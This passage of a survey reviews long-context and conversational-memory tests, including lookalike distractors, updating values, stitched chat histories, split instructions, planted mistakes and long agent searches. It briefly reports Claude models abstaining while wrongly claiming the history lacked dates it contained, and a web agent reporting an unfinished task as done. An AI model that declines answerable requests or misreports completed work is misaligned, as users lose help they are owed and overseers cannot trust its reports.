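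*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested lookups among 300 records, or about 20,000 tokens. Every model was always right when the other records were unrelated filler, but accuracy fell when those records had the needle's format and described different people or things. Liu found almost no harm from such lookalikes in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens. Lookalikes may cause problems only when there are many of them, which would also fit the trouble models had with LongBioBench's hundreds of biographies.

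*GraphNIAH* (2026) tested three recent models on questions about graphs and found no obvious effect from five types of distractor text. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy, for instance, stayed between 41% and 50%. But the types included essays, code and Wikipedia articles, which probably compete little with a question about a graph. The result therefore suggests that different kinds of unrelated text have similar effects, but it doesn't show how related text would affect accuracy. Length also had little clear effect. From 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

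Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, make the broadest claim, that difficulty telling similar documents apart limits models more than length does. They wrote 483 questions and checked that the collection contained near misses for them, such as a document with the right subject but the wrong year. Search systems did much worse as the collection grew from 64,000 tokens to 326 million. The best one placed 93% of the needed documents in its top ten at the smallest size and 68% at the largest. When a question needed several documents, it found all of them 80% of the time at the smallest size and 30% at the largest.

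Models that read the whole collection declined much less. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 3.55 at 64,000 tokens to 3.28 at a million, and Grok 4.1 Fast's fell from 3.45 to 3.01. These figures are not evidence for the claim about length, because the amount of text and the number of near misses increased together. Most of the added documents were drawn at random from the collection, so the share of near misses did not necessarily rise with context size. Repeating the test with neutral filler at the same sizes would show how much of the decline came from length.

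### Values that have since changed

In a working session, some competing statements are out of date, such as a setting the user later corrected or an agent's own abandoned attempt. The order of these statements shows which one is current, unlike the order of the two codes for the river in Liu's test.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with a stream of updates. The model tracks up to 46 categories whose values keep changing. "Visual art" might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat and finally seascape, with updates to "tools" and "landform" mixed in. At the end, the model must give the latest value of each category. Psychologists call the equivalent difficulty in people proactive interference, in which something learned earlier makes its replacement harder to remember.

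Wang and Sun tracked all 46 categories and raised the number of updates per category from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number, so going from 10 updates to 100 lowered it about as much as going from 3 to 30. The largest models still did fairly well at 400 updates, but nearly all medium-sized ones, which had started with perfect scores, got nothing right. Larger open-weight models were less affected, while a larger context window made no measurable difference.

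At first, the models' wrong answers were values from just before the latest one. As updates accumulated, the models gave much older values, and eventually many that had never appeared in the stream. The early mistakes are more dangerous in a session, because a value that was correct a few steps ago looks plausible and may still partly work.

More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. The stream always had 46 categories with 125 or 350 updates each, and only the number of categories in the question changed. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories, but its accuracy fell below 5% when asked about all 46. Wang and Sun take this as evidence that interference does harm independently of length. The length of the stream alone did not make the model fail, but neither did the outdated values, of which there were at least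 124 for each of the two categories. The model failed when it had to keep track of many changing items at once, which is also a harder task in itself.

Wang and Sun inserted instructions to ignore old values, such as telling the models to forget all previous updates to a category, but accuracy improved by less than 10 points at 100 updates. With the instruction in place, models often wrongly answered with a value from just before it. Asking the model to reason first did not help in three of four comparisons.

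A staged exchange worked much better. About 120 updates before the end, Wang and Sun inserted a question about the current values, a made-up assistant reply, and a new user message introducing the remaining updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. All the old values were still in the context, so dividing the text into turns made a large difference. A padded test written as one long message could therefore give a different result from a conversation with the same content.

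Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, so their figures probably overstate the problem for current models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores almost perfectly on MRCR, which requires it to tell eight matching requests apart by their order. Wang and Sun's test is also more extreme than most sessions, in which a setting changes a few times instead of hundreds and the model needs only some of the current values at each step. But the test is easier in one way, because it labels every update with its category. In a session, a user may replace an earlier decision with a remark like "let's go back to the other approach", and the model has to work out which statements are now out of date.

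## Long chat histories made from separate sessions

In tests of conversational memory, the model usually answers a question about a chat history assembled from separate sessions. Testers write a few short sessions that contain the evidence, place them among dozens of unrelated sessions, and date them all in order, so the test has the same structure as a needle test.

### How LongMemEval builds a history

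*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) began with a list of 164 user attributes, covering areas such as belongings and life events. For each attribute, a language model wrote paragraphs about an imaginary user's life and suggested questions about them. Human experts then rewrote the questions and split each answer into separate statements of evidence.

Each statement got its own session, in which a language model played both the user and the assistant. The simulated user had to bring up the fact indirectly. For example, the user might ask for help with car insurance and mention buying a car along the way. People edited the sessions to make sure the fact was there, vary its position and make the wording more natural. Most questions need evidence from several sessions, up to six.

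The unrelated sessions are either chats from public collections or simulated chats about attributes that don't conflict with the evidence. A script inserts the evidence sessions at random points and gives every session a plausible date. The standard history has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens, and a longer version has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

*ContextFact* (2026) reports that 133 of the 500 questions require the model to combine several sessions. Another 133 are about dates or the order of events, 78 are about a fact that later changed, and the remaining 156 draw on a single session. Wu and colleagues also gave 30 of the questions a false premise, so the right response is to say that the history doesn't contain the answer.

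### Full histories compared with the relevant parts

GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly with only the evidence sessions in context and 60.6% with the full 115,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, at 45.4%. Having GPT-4o take notes on the history before answering raised both of its scores by a few points but did not change the gap between them.

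Chroma ran a similar comparison on newer models in 2025 and cut the history much further. It used 306 questions that involved several sessions, dates or changed facts, after dropping 38 that were ambiguous or had no answer. The short version of each history contained only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens instead of 113,000. The Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen models all did clearly better with the short version. Letting the models reason first improved scores on both versions, but the gap remained.

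The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they often declined to answer, as they had with the distractors about writing advice. When Chroma asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, though it did. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 abstained so often on full histories that they scored below older Claude models. Every question that Chroma kept had an answer, so abstaining could only lower their scores, though it would have helped on a test with more false-premise questions.

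Neither comparison isolates the effect of length, because the short versions also remove competing sessions and the need to search. Chroma's short version removes most of the conversation around each relevant passage as well, since an average session has about 2,300 tokens. A full-length history padded with neutral filler would help separate these effects, but neither group tried one.

### What stitching leaves out

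Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond a Million Tokens* that joining short sessions produces abrupt changes of topic, which make the sessions easy to tell apart. For example, a chat about car insurance makes sense without the chats about Python and Roman history on either side of it, so the model can treat it as a small document and ignore the rest.

In real conversations, people often refer back to earlier messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a chat log in which a user who had asked for citations wrote only that the second one was not working. The message identifies the citation only by its place in the previous reply. People who talk for a long time also settle on short names for things, whereas in each stitched session the user has to explain things from the beginning.

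Changes of plan also differ in real chats. LongMemEval includes changed facts, but the old and new values are in sessions that each make sense alone. In another real chat, a user asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP and three turns later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model had to work out which parts of the earlier request the user still wanted. It wrote the new code but kept a setting that belonged to UMAP, which introduced a bug. When the earlier reply was removed from the context, the model wrote correct code.

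Some facts also become important only because of a later turn. A remark that a room has no projector matters little until someone decides to hold a talk there. In a stitched history, usually only the tester's final question can make an earlier fact important.

Chat histories joined from separate sessions resemble some real use. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify users' later messages in public chat logs and found that 36.4% could be answered without any earlier text. Some of the conversations they read were a series of loosely related requests. Nearly two thirds of the later messages did depend on earlier text, but often only on the previous exchange.

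### Generated histories with more connections

LoCoMo, released in 2024 by Maharana and colleagues, was an early attempt at a connected history. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) describes how it was built. Two simulated speakers each get a personality and a timeline of linked life events, then chat over as many as 32 sessions, and people check the result for consistency. According to *SGMem* (2025), long-context models and retrieval systems both did worse than humans on LoCoMo's questions. But the average conversation has only about 16,000 tokens and is between two friends, with no assistant.

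*UTILMEM*, from August 2026, adds related sessions instead of a storyline. A language model turns public material, such as students' chats with an AI tutor and questions about personal finance, into sessions for one plausible user. *UTILMEM* keeps only questions whose answers get worse when some evidence sessions are missing. For each evidence session, a model then writes distractor sessions that reuse 5 to 10 of its keywords for a different purpose. If the evidence is about marathon training, a distractor might be about a software release that also has a schedule, a long run and a recovery plan.

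In its most informative experiment, three Qwen models always had all the evidence in context while the number of extra sessions grew to 40. A score of 100 means the answer is as good as a reference answer written from the evidence alone. With ten extra sessions, related ones lowered the score by 8 to 19 points more than unrelated ones. With 40, the scores were 47 to 57 with related sessions and about 57 to 60 with unrelated ones. For the two larger models, the difference had shrunk to about 4 points or less, so 40 unrelated sessions did nearly as much harm as 40 related ones.

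The cause of the steep early drop in these scores is less certain. With no extra sessions, the scored answer is a light paraphrase of the reference, so it scores near 100 by design. Once any session is added, the model writes a new answer, and a good plan or summary can differ from the reference without being worse. Part of the loss that *UTILMEM* attributes to the first few distractors may come from this change. The comparison between related and unrelated sessions doesn't have this problem.

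Tavakoli and colleagues came closest to a single continuous conversation. For their test, BEAM, a language model writes a plan with a user profile, family and friends, a timeline and a storyline that unfolds in stages. It then writes the user's messages from the plan, while one model plays the assistant and another answers the assistant's questions or follows up. A further step adds contradictions, changed facts and standing instructions. The longest conversations, at 10 million tokens, use ten linked plans. People rated the conversations about 4.5 out of 5 for coherence and realism, and checked the test's 2,000 questions.

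| Test | Length in tokens | Shared vocabulary | Later sessions build on earlier ones | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 115,000 or 1.5 million | Little | No | In separate sessions |
| LoCoMo | About 16,000 | Yes | Yes, through the timelines | Not in the questions |
| *UTILMEM* | 80,000 to 220,000 | Yes, by design | No | Distractors may not contradict the evidence |
| BEAM | 100,000 to 10 million | Yes | Yes, through the plan | Yes |

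BEAM's scores run from 0 to 1. The next table covers the three models whose context windows can hold a million tokens, each given the whole conversation.

| Model | All questions, 100,000 tokens | All questions, 1 million | Changed facts, 100,000 | Changed facts, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

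Tavakoli and colleagues conclude that even models with million-token windows struggle as conversations get longer. But the models were already struggling at 100,000 tokens, and Llama's average score then rose slightly. Scores on questions about changed facts decline more consistently, though each score is based on only a few dozen questions. On questions about contradictions, no model scored above 0.06 at any length.

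Giving the models only five retrieved exchanges instead of the whole million tokens raised their average scores. Llama's entire gain came from questions that the conversation could not answer, where its score rose from 0.22 to 0.74. Its average on all other questions fell slightly. Llama's error on long histories was to answer when it should have declined, the opposite of Claude's error in Chroma's test.

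BEAM has no stitched version with the same facts and questions, so models' low scores on it don't show that continuity makes a history harder. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier.

All four tests also use prefilled histories, so the tested model takes no part in the conversation it is asked about. In *AMemGym*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) argue that such a history cannot reflect the consequences of the tested model's own choices. For instance, a model that asks a clarifying question may learn something the recorded assistant did not. In their alternative, a simulated user opens each session with a fixed message that reveals certain facts, and the tested model then carries on the conversation. The tested model therefore writes the assistant's half of the history, though the user is still a language model following a script.

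### Messages between real people

For *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations to compare with LoCoMo, which several of them had helped create. They recruited ten Americans aged 18 to 25 and had each exchange messages with two partners for up to 21 days. This produced ten conversations of about 17,000 tokens each.

The real messages contained typos, slang and abbreviations. People often sent several in a row, once as many as 68. About half of the replies came within a couple of minutes, but the longest gap was almost 28 hours. The participants expressed a wider range of emotions than LoCoMo's generated speakers and differed more from one another. LoCoMo's speakers were intimate from the start and overly empathetic, while the real pairs grew closer over time. Some of these results may reflect the setup, which required participants to send at least 50 messages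 a day and include small talk and personal stories.

Separate annotators wrote 728 questions about the conversations. With the whole conversation in context, GPT-4o got 52% right when the answer depended on several sessions and 74% when it depended on dates or order. These scores are low for such a short text. Lee and colleagues compared only the style of real and generated conversations, not how well models remember them, so it is unclear whether real messages are harder to search.

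Replacing each conversation with a list of events in the speakers' lives, which annotators had compiled session by session, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on questions that drew on several sessions from 52% to 27%. The lists apparently left out details that seemed minor in their own session but mattered when combined with details from another.

### The same instructions all at once or turn by turn

The tests so far vary what a finished history contains. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) kept the user's information fixed and varied whether it came in one message or several. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into fragments. One math problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball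 fight, then gives the other facts in later messages.

In each run, a model got the original instruction, the fragments as a single list, or one fragment per turn from a simulated user. The list condition was included to check whether splitting the instruction lost information. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each condition. The table gives GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

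| Task | Original instruction | All fragments in one list | One fragment per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, the list retained 95% of the original score, while the turn-by-turn version retained only 61%. Most of these conversations are short, so length cannot explain the loss. The models often answered before they had the necessary facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction also more than doubled, to about 50 points.

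In one variation, the user repeated all the fragments in a final message after giving the last one. GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model had scored 90.9 when it received the list with no conversation before it. The final message held all the information in both cases, so the remaining 14-point gap is roughly the harm done by the earlier exchange, including the model's own replies, which padding with unrelated text could not have revealed.

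Researchers disagree about how far the result applies to real conversations. Laban and Hayashi think their experiments probably underestimate the problem, because their simulated user always supplies everything needed and never goes off topic. Huang and colleagues reply that real users change topic and often send self-contained requests, whereas in the simulations every message is a fragment of one task. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had the same trouble even when the instruction was split into just two messages.

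*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. Consistent with this, *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that several models lost at least 31% on the split math problems, and that training them on such conversations recovered 75% to 100% of the gap. The models could evidently do the task but had learned to handle it poorly when it came in pieces.

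Newer models also show the drop. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment in September 2026 on all six tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points and xAI's Grok 4.5 lost 16, compared with 19 for the older GPT-4o under the same conditions. Grok had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so ranking the models by that score would give a different order from ranking them by loss.

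Li and colleagues then replaced every earlier model reply in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the typical loss, because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. On tasks with a clear right answer, the change turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. Scores rose by 22 points on calls to software tools but fell by 13 on programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained usable code.

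In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers replaced each of the model's replies with "Acknowledged" repeated to match the original word count. The gain was 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for a single "Acknowledged", so the benefit came from removing what the model had said, not from shortening the context. Most of the loss remained even without those replies. The user's facts were still spread over several messages, and the last message contained only one of them.

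## Agent histories that contain the model's own work and mistakes

In the split-instruction conversations, researchers could replace a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and the conversation remained usable. This is rarely possible with an agent's history, because the agent's work consists of its replies and the tool results they led to. Text from another source can't replace them either, because nobody knows in advance which commands the model will run or which mistakes it will make. Some researchers have therefore used tasks simple enough for a script to write a believable history, while others have recorded agents at work and studied where they failed.

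### A running sum with planted mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user names one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the model should answer 12 and then 7. In the main experiments, models had to answer without reasoning first.

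Sinha and colleagues began with Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion. All except the smallest of each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A small, constant error rate would also end most long runs eventually, as in GraphWalks' chains of lookups, but here the accuracy of individual turns fell as the run went on. (A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.)

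Either the longer context or the mistakes already in it could have caused the decline. To find out, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with scripted ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100 each time. With no mistakes in the history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect with the same error-free history. As the share of mistakes rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell consistently, even in these three models, so a test that used only an error-free history of the same length would have missed the problem in them.

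Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it resembles how a model learns from examples in a prompt. Training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong sums another wrong sum is a likely continuation. This would explain why larger models are no less affected, though the experiment doesn't test the explanation.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used thinking mode. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whatever the error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, and the software removes their old reasoning from the context after each turn, which may weaken the influence of earlier turns. Prompting ordinary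 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but in this task the latest total holds everything the model needs from the past, which is true of few real tasks.

The scripted replies make this a prefilled history, so the experiment shows how models respond to mistakes presented as their own. To look for the pattern in real agents, Sinha and colleagues read published descriptions of failed runs on three sets of agent tasks. They estimate that similar behavior occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). One shopping agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are weak evidence that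 mistakes in the history cause the behavior, since an agent might repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one. The descriptions also cover only failed runs, so they can't show how often agents make a mistake and recover.

### A counter that fails only with added text

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) keeps the model's actual replies in the history and scores several parts of each reply separately. The model receives the rules of a ledger once, followed by 400 records, one per message. Each record has a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random token. The model must reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If the code has appeared before, the model must report a duplicate instead of processing the record.

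Serval tested Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off and repeated the main conditions on two machines. With nothing added, the counter made no errors in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, on either machine. Serval then inserted text before each new message but kept it out of the history, so it did not accumulate during a run. The table gives the results from the second machine.

| Text before each message | Runs | Runs with a counter error | Median prompt at step 100, in tokens |
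|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 5,861 |
| Irrelevant prose and invented codes | 20 | 20 | 6,668 |
| A list of the codes seen so far | 20 | 20 | 6,250 |
| The rules again | 8 | 6 | Not given |

The irrelevant text made the prompt only about 14% longer, yet it made the counter go wrong in every run on both machines. Once wrong, the counter rarely recovered, and on the second machine 5,072 of the 8,000 replies had the wrong number. The same text had little measurable effect on copying the code and adding the two numbers, where the error rate was 0.77% without it and 0.58% with it, though the first machine's results do not rule out an increase of up to 62%.

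Useful text also harmed performance. The list of earlier codes cut errors in recognizing duplicates to about a quarter, but the first counter error came at a median of step 18, compared with step 114 for the longer irrelevant text. The counter failed about as early and about as often when Serval kept the list's layout but filled it with codes that never appeared in the ledger. This comparison was too imprecise to establish whether the list's relevance harmed the counter, as Serval had first suspected.

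Another experiment tested where the model gets the count from. Around step 100, Serval changed the counter in one of the model's replies to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a line giving the last valid count, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The model apparently reads its previous reply and adds one, which gives it no way to notice a wrong number. The measure that Sinha and colleagues use would count all the later replies as correct, because it only checks each update against the previous answer.

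The reminder also protected the counter from the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps with that text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder and in none with one. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, 19 of 20 runs failed. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, eight were then correct for at least five steps, but four of those later failed again. The reminders came from the test script, which always had the true count. An agent in real use would need some other reliable record.

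A padded test can therefore produce a failure that the unpadded task doesn't have, and Serval's results suggest how it can also miss a real one. Without padding, the model became worse at recognizing duplicates in the second half of the ledger. On the first machine, it wrongly reported a new code as a duplicate once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterward. It also missed some real duplicates whose first appearance was 150 or 300 steps back, while duplicates from 5 or 40 steps back became no harder to recognize. Padding a short ledger to the same length would have given the model few old codes to confuse with new ones, so the test would probably have shown few of these false alarms.

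These results come from one small, compressed model on an artificial task with instructions in French. Serval did not test the inserted text on larger models or with thinking turned on. The results show that padding can disrupt a task in this way, but they provide little evidence of how often it does so in current agents.

### Search results and the model's own summaries

Most agents have to search for information, and their searches bring in distractors that a script choosing at random would not. In *Haystack Engineering*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a test called HaystackCraft from nearly 7 million English Wikipedia articles and the links between them. For each of 500 questions, they put the articles with the answer in the context and filled the remaining space with the articles that a search system ranked highest. One system matched words (BM25), another matched meaning (embeddings),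 and a third combined the two. They also reordered each system's results with a version of PageRank, which favors articles that many other relevant articles link to.

All 12 models did worse as the context grew to 128,000 tokens. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the words of the answer match the reference. With BM25, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 76.0 to 67.6 and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 67.7 to 30.7. At the larger sizes, 11 of the 12 models had more trouble with articles found by meaning than with articles found by matching words. Reordering by links made the contexts easier. For example, it raised Llama 3.1 70B's score with the combined system at 128,000 tokens from 25.1 to 36.2.

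The order of the articles also mattered for some models. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 51.7 at 128,000 tokens when the BM25 articles were in ranked order, as a search system would supply them, and 38.9 when in random order. Llama 3.1 70B scored about the same either way. Many needle tests place their material at random, so their scores may not reflect how well some models handle search results.

In the second part of the test, the model helps create its own context. After reading the articles, it writes a summary of its findings and a refined question. The search system uses that question to find new articles, which the model reads along with its earlier summaries. Li and colleagues ran eight models through one, two or three rounds on 100 of the questions. The table gives scores with BM25 and reordering by links. In the condition without distractors, the context holds only the articles needed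 for the answer and the model's own summaries.

| Model | No distractors, one round | No distractors, three rounds | 128,000 tokens, one round | 128,000 tokens, three rounds | 128,000 tokens, model may stop early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 63.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.9 | 40.8 | 72.5 | 40.7 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 69.1 | 69.7 | 54.8 | 62.0 |

Without distractors, two extra rounds lowered GPT-5's score by 6.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 6.8. In a single round, 128,000 tokens of search results lowered their scores by 3.1 and 6.2 points. With only 100 questions, these differences are too small to show whether the extra rounds or the search results had the larger effect. Together, they lowered GPT-5's score by 15 points and Gemini's by 21. GPT-5 mini lost 39 points over three rounds even without distractors. That drop is far too large to be noise,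 and neither long inputs nor misleading articles can explain it.

In one of several failures that Li and colleagues print, the question asks which body of water is near the place where John Dury died. Gemma 3 12B wrote in its first summary that Dury died in Edinburgh, which was his birthplace. It then refined its question to ask about the water near Edinburgh, retrieved articles about Edinburgh, and gave the Firth of Forth as its final answer. Much as with Serval's counter, the model treated its own earlier statement as settled, but here the mistake also determined what it read next.

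In a less alarming example, GPT-5 was asked what year the Brazilian republic was formed, refined the question to ask for the date too, and answered "15 November 1889" instead of "1889". Under the usual formula for word overlap, that answer earns half the points, though few users would object to it. GPT-5 mini turned one open question into a yes-or-no question and another into multiple choice, and its final answers were "Yes" and "A". These losses depend heavily on the test's design, in which each refined question replaces the previous one in the prompt. By the last round, the prompt may no longer contain what the user originally asked. In an ordinary agent session, the user's request usually stays in the context, at least until the software shortens the history.

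The last column of the table also suggests that the design was part of the cause. When GPT-5 mini could stop as soon as it was confident, it lost 7 points instead of 32, so much of the loss came from making it rewrite questions it could already answer. Even so, none of the models reliably improved on its one-round score, although extra searches are supposed to help with questions like these. Gemini failed differently in the printed example. It overlooked a state's nickname in the articles and repeated in the second round that they did not give one.

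### Long searches that end too early

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied searches in which the original question stayed in place while the history grew over as many as 100 turns. They gave four open-weight models search tools and hard questions from three existing sets, including BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts that can take dozens of web searches to find. They left out closed models because their reasoning, which the study needed, is usually hidden.

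Longer searches succeeded less often. Early wrong answers were mostly confident. In longer searches, the models increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer that they said they could not confirm, long before their context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens were full. On BrowseComp, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's searches ended in one of these two ways. These endings were also common when a model failed on a question that it answered correctly in most of its other attempts, so the models were often giving up on questions they could solve.

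As with the logs of coding agents, this pattern alone doesn't show that the context did harm, because harder questions take longer. Xia and colleagues had a language model label each step of a search as a struggle if it showed repeated failure or no progress. Among searches of similar length, those with a larger share of struggling steps more often ended in giving up or an unsure wrong answer. Longer searches also ended this way more often than shorter ones with a similar share of struggling steps. This fits the results of planting mistakes in the running sum, but here nobody controlled the mistakes. The comparison also did not hold difficulty constant, so harder questions could have caused both the struggling and the giving up.

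Changing the context provides better evidence. The table shows GLM-4.7's results on BrowseComp, in percent except for the last column.

| What the model keeps | Correct | Gave up or unsure and wrong | Ran out of turns or space | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 33.8 | 58.2 | 0.0 | 27.7 |
| Everything except older tool results | 42.0 | 39.0 | 5.8 | 50.3 |
| A summary, once the history reaches 32,000 tokens | 49.0 | 1.4 | 41.6 | 62.8 |

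Replacing the history with a summary almost eliminated early endings, but most of those searches then continued until the limit without becoming correct. Accuracy rose by 15 points, and the model made more than twice as many tool calls. Telling the model to continue without changing its history only lowered the share of early endings from 58.2% to 57.8%. Something in the accumulated context was evidently making the model stop early. Xia and colleagues think it was the record of failed attempts, but a summary also shortens the context, so the comparison can't separate the effect of removing that record from the effect of shortening the context.

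In the row for older tool results, removing only what the tools had returned also helped, which suggests that the model's own words are not the only problem. *LexiHorizon* (2026) reports a similar result for search agents trained with the model's full reasoning and actions but only the recent search results. These agents made better use of long searches. The paper attributes this to old results interfering with the current search. That would make the old results, which came from the agent's own earlier queries, distractors of the kind Gao and colleagues studied.

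### Records of other tasks as filler

A tester can also fill an agent's context with real work from other tasks. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split web tasks into two steps, the second of which only makes sense to an agent that remembers the first. For instance, an agent might look for hotels near an airport and later get a request for restaurants near "that airport". Between the two steps, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context was between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens long. Each record listed the agent's thoughts, actions, reflections and web addresses.

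GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from 44.4% of the tasks without the inserted records to 2.7% at 150,000 tokens, and o4-mini's fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. In many runs, the agent repeated the same useless action until it reached the step limit. In others, it retained only part of the first step. For example, one agent returned to the right cruise company's website but made a general search without specifying the route from Miami to the Bahamas, then reported the task as finished.

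When agents failed to return to the right website, they usually continued the last inserted task. For example, an agent that should have looked for a park map on the Six Flags website kept searching for restaurants on Yelp. Prose filler can't cause this error because it contains no task to continue. Chung and colleagues had removed every task that could reasonably be mistaken for the first step, so the inserted records would be close to neutral in a test of whether the agent could find the fact it needed. They could still draw the agent away from its instruction.

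The drop has another possible cause. To imitate a user who had moved on, Chung and colleagues also placed the agent on the last page of the last inserted task, so it had to leave an unrelated site before starting. Agents in the version without inserted records did not have to do this. A version that moved the agent but added no records would have shown how much this mattered. The types of error showed no clear trend with length, which is some reason to suspect that the interruption itself did part of the harm.

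In *MemoryArena* (2026), later sessions depend on earlier ones, and agents completed fewer subtasks as the chain went on. This held both for models that read the full history and for systems with a separate memory. In a web search task with records longer than 122,000 tokens, the completion rate fell faster for the models that read the full history. Some decline would occur even with perfect memory, because a subtask becomes harder when an earlier one it builds on went wrong.

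Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) built by far the largest collection of agent records for *LongMemEval-V2*, a successor to the 2024 chat test. They ran web agents based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini on tasks in a shop, a forum and two kinds of business software. This produced 1,540 records, 52% of which ended in success. Experts read the records and wrote 451 questions about what a colleague would learn on the job, such as where a button is or which step tends to fail. They kept questions that at least two of four leading models got wrong without the records.

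Annotators first noted which records answered their questions. A coding agent then proposed other records that contained the answers, and experts checked its proposals for the core set. A script assembled the records into haystacks of 100 or about 500, keeping the answers rare and balancing successful and failed runs. Answering a question takes only 1.4 records on average. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept the failed runs because many questions can be answered only from one. Someone padding a test with filler would have no reason to include traces of a failed attempt.

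The haystacks contain about 25 million and 115 million tokens, far more than any of the tested models can read at once. The test therefore measures memory systems, which store the records and pass at most 200,000 tokens to a model that answers. The best system got 72.5% right. In a preliminary experiment on how models read such records, GPT-5.4-mini answered 65.3% of the questions correctly when given the complete records that contained the answers, and 86.3% when given only the relevant excerpts with notes on procedures. Some complete records did not fit in the context window, so the gap doesn't measure distraction alone.

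These records have realistic content, but the script joins unrelated agent runs into one haystack, and the model that answers did not choose the actions in them. The test therefore represents an assistant searching a company's old logs fairly well, but it represents an agent in the middle of a single long job less well.

### Breakdowns with a limited context

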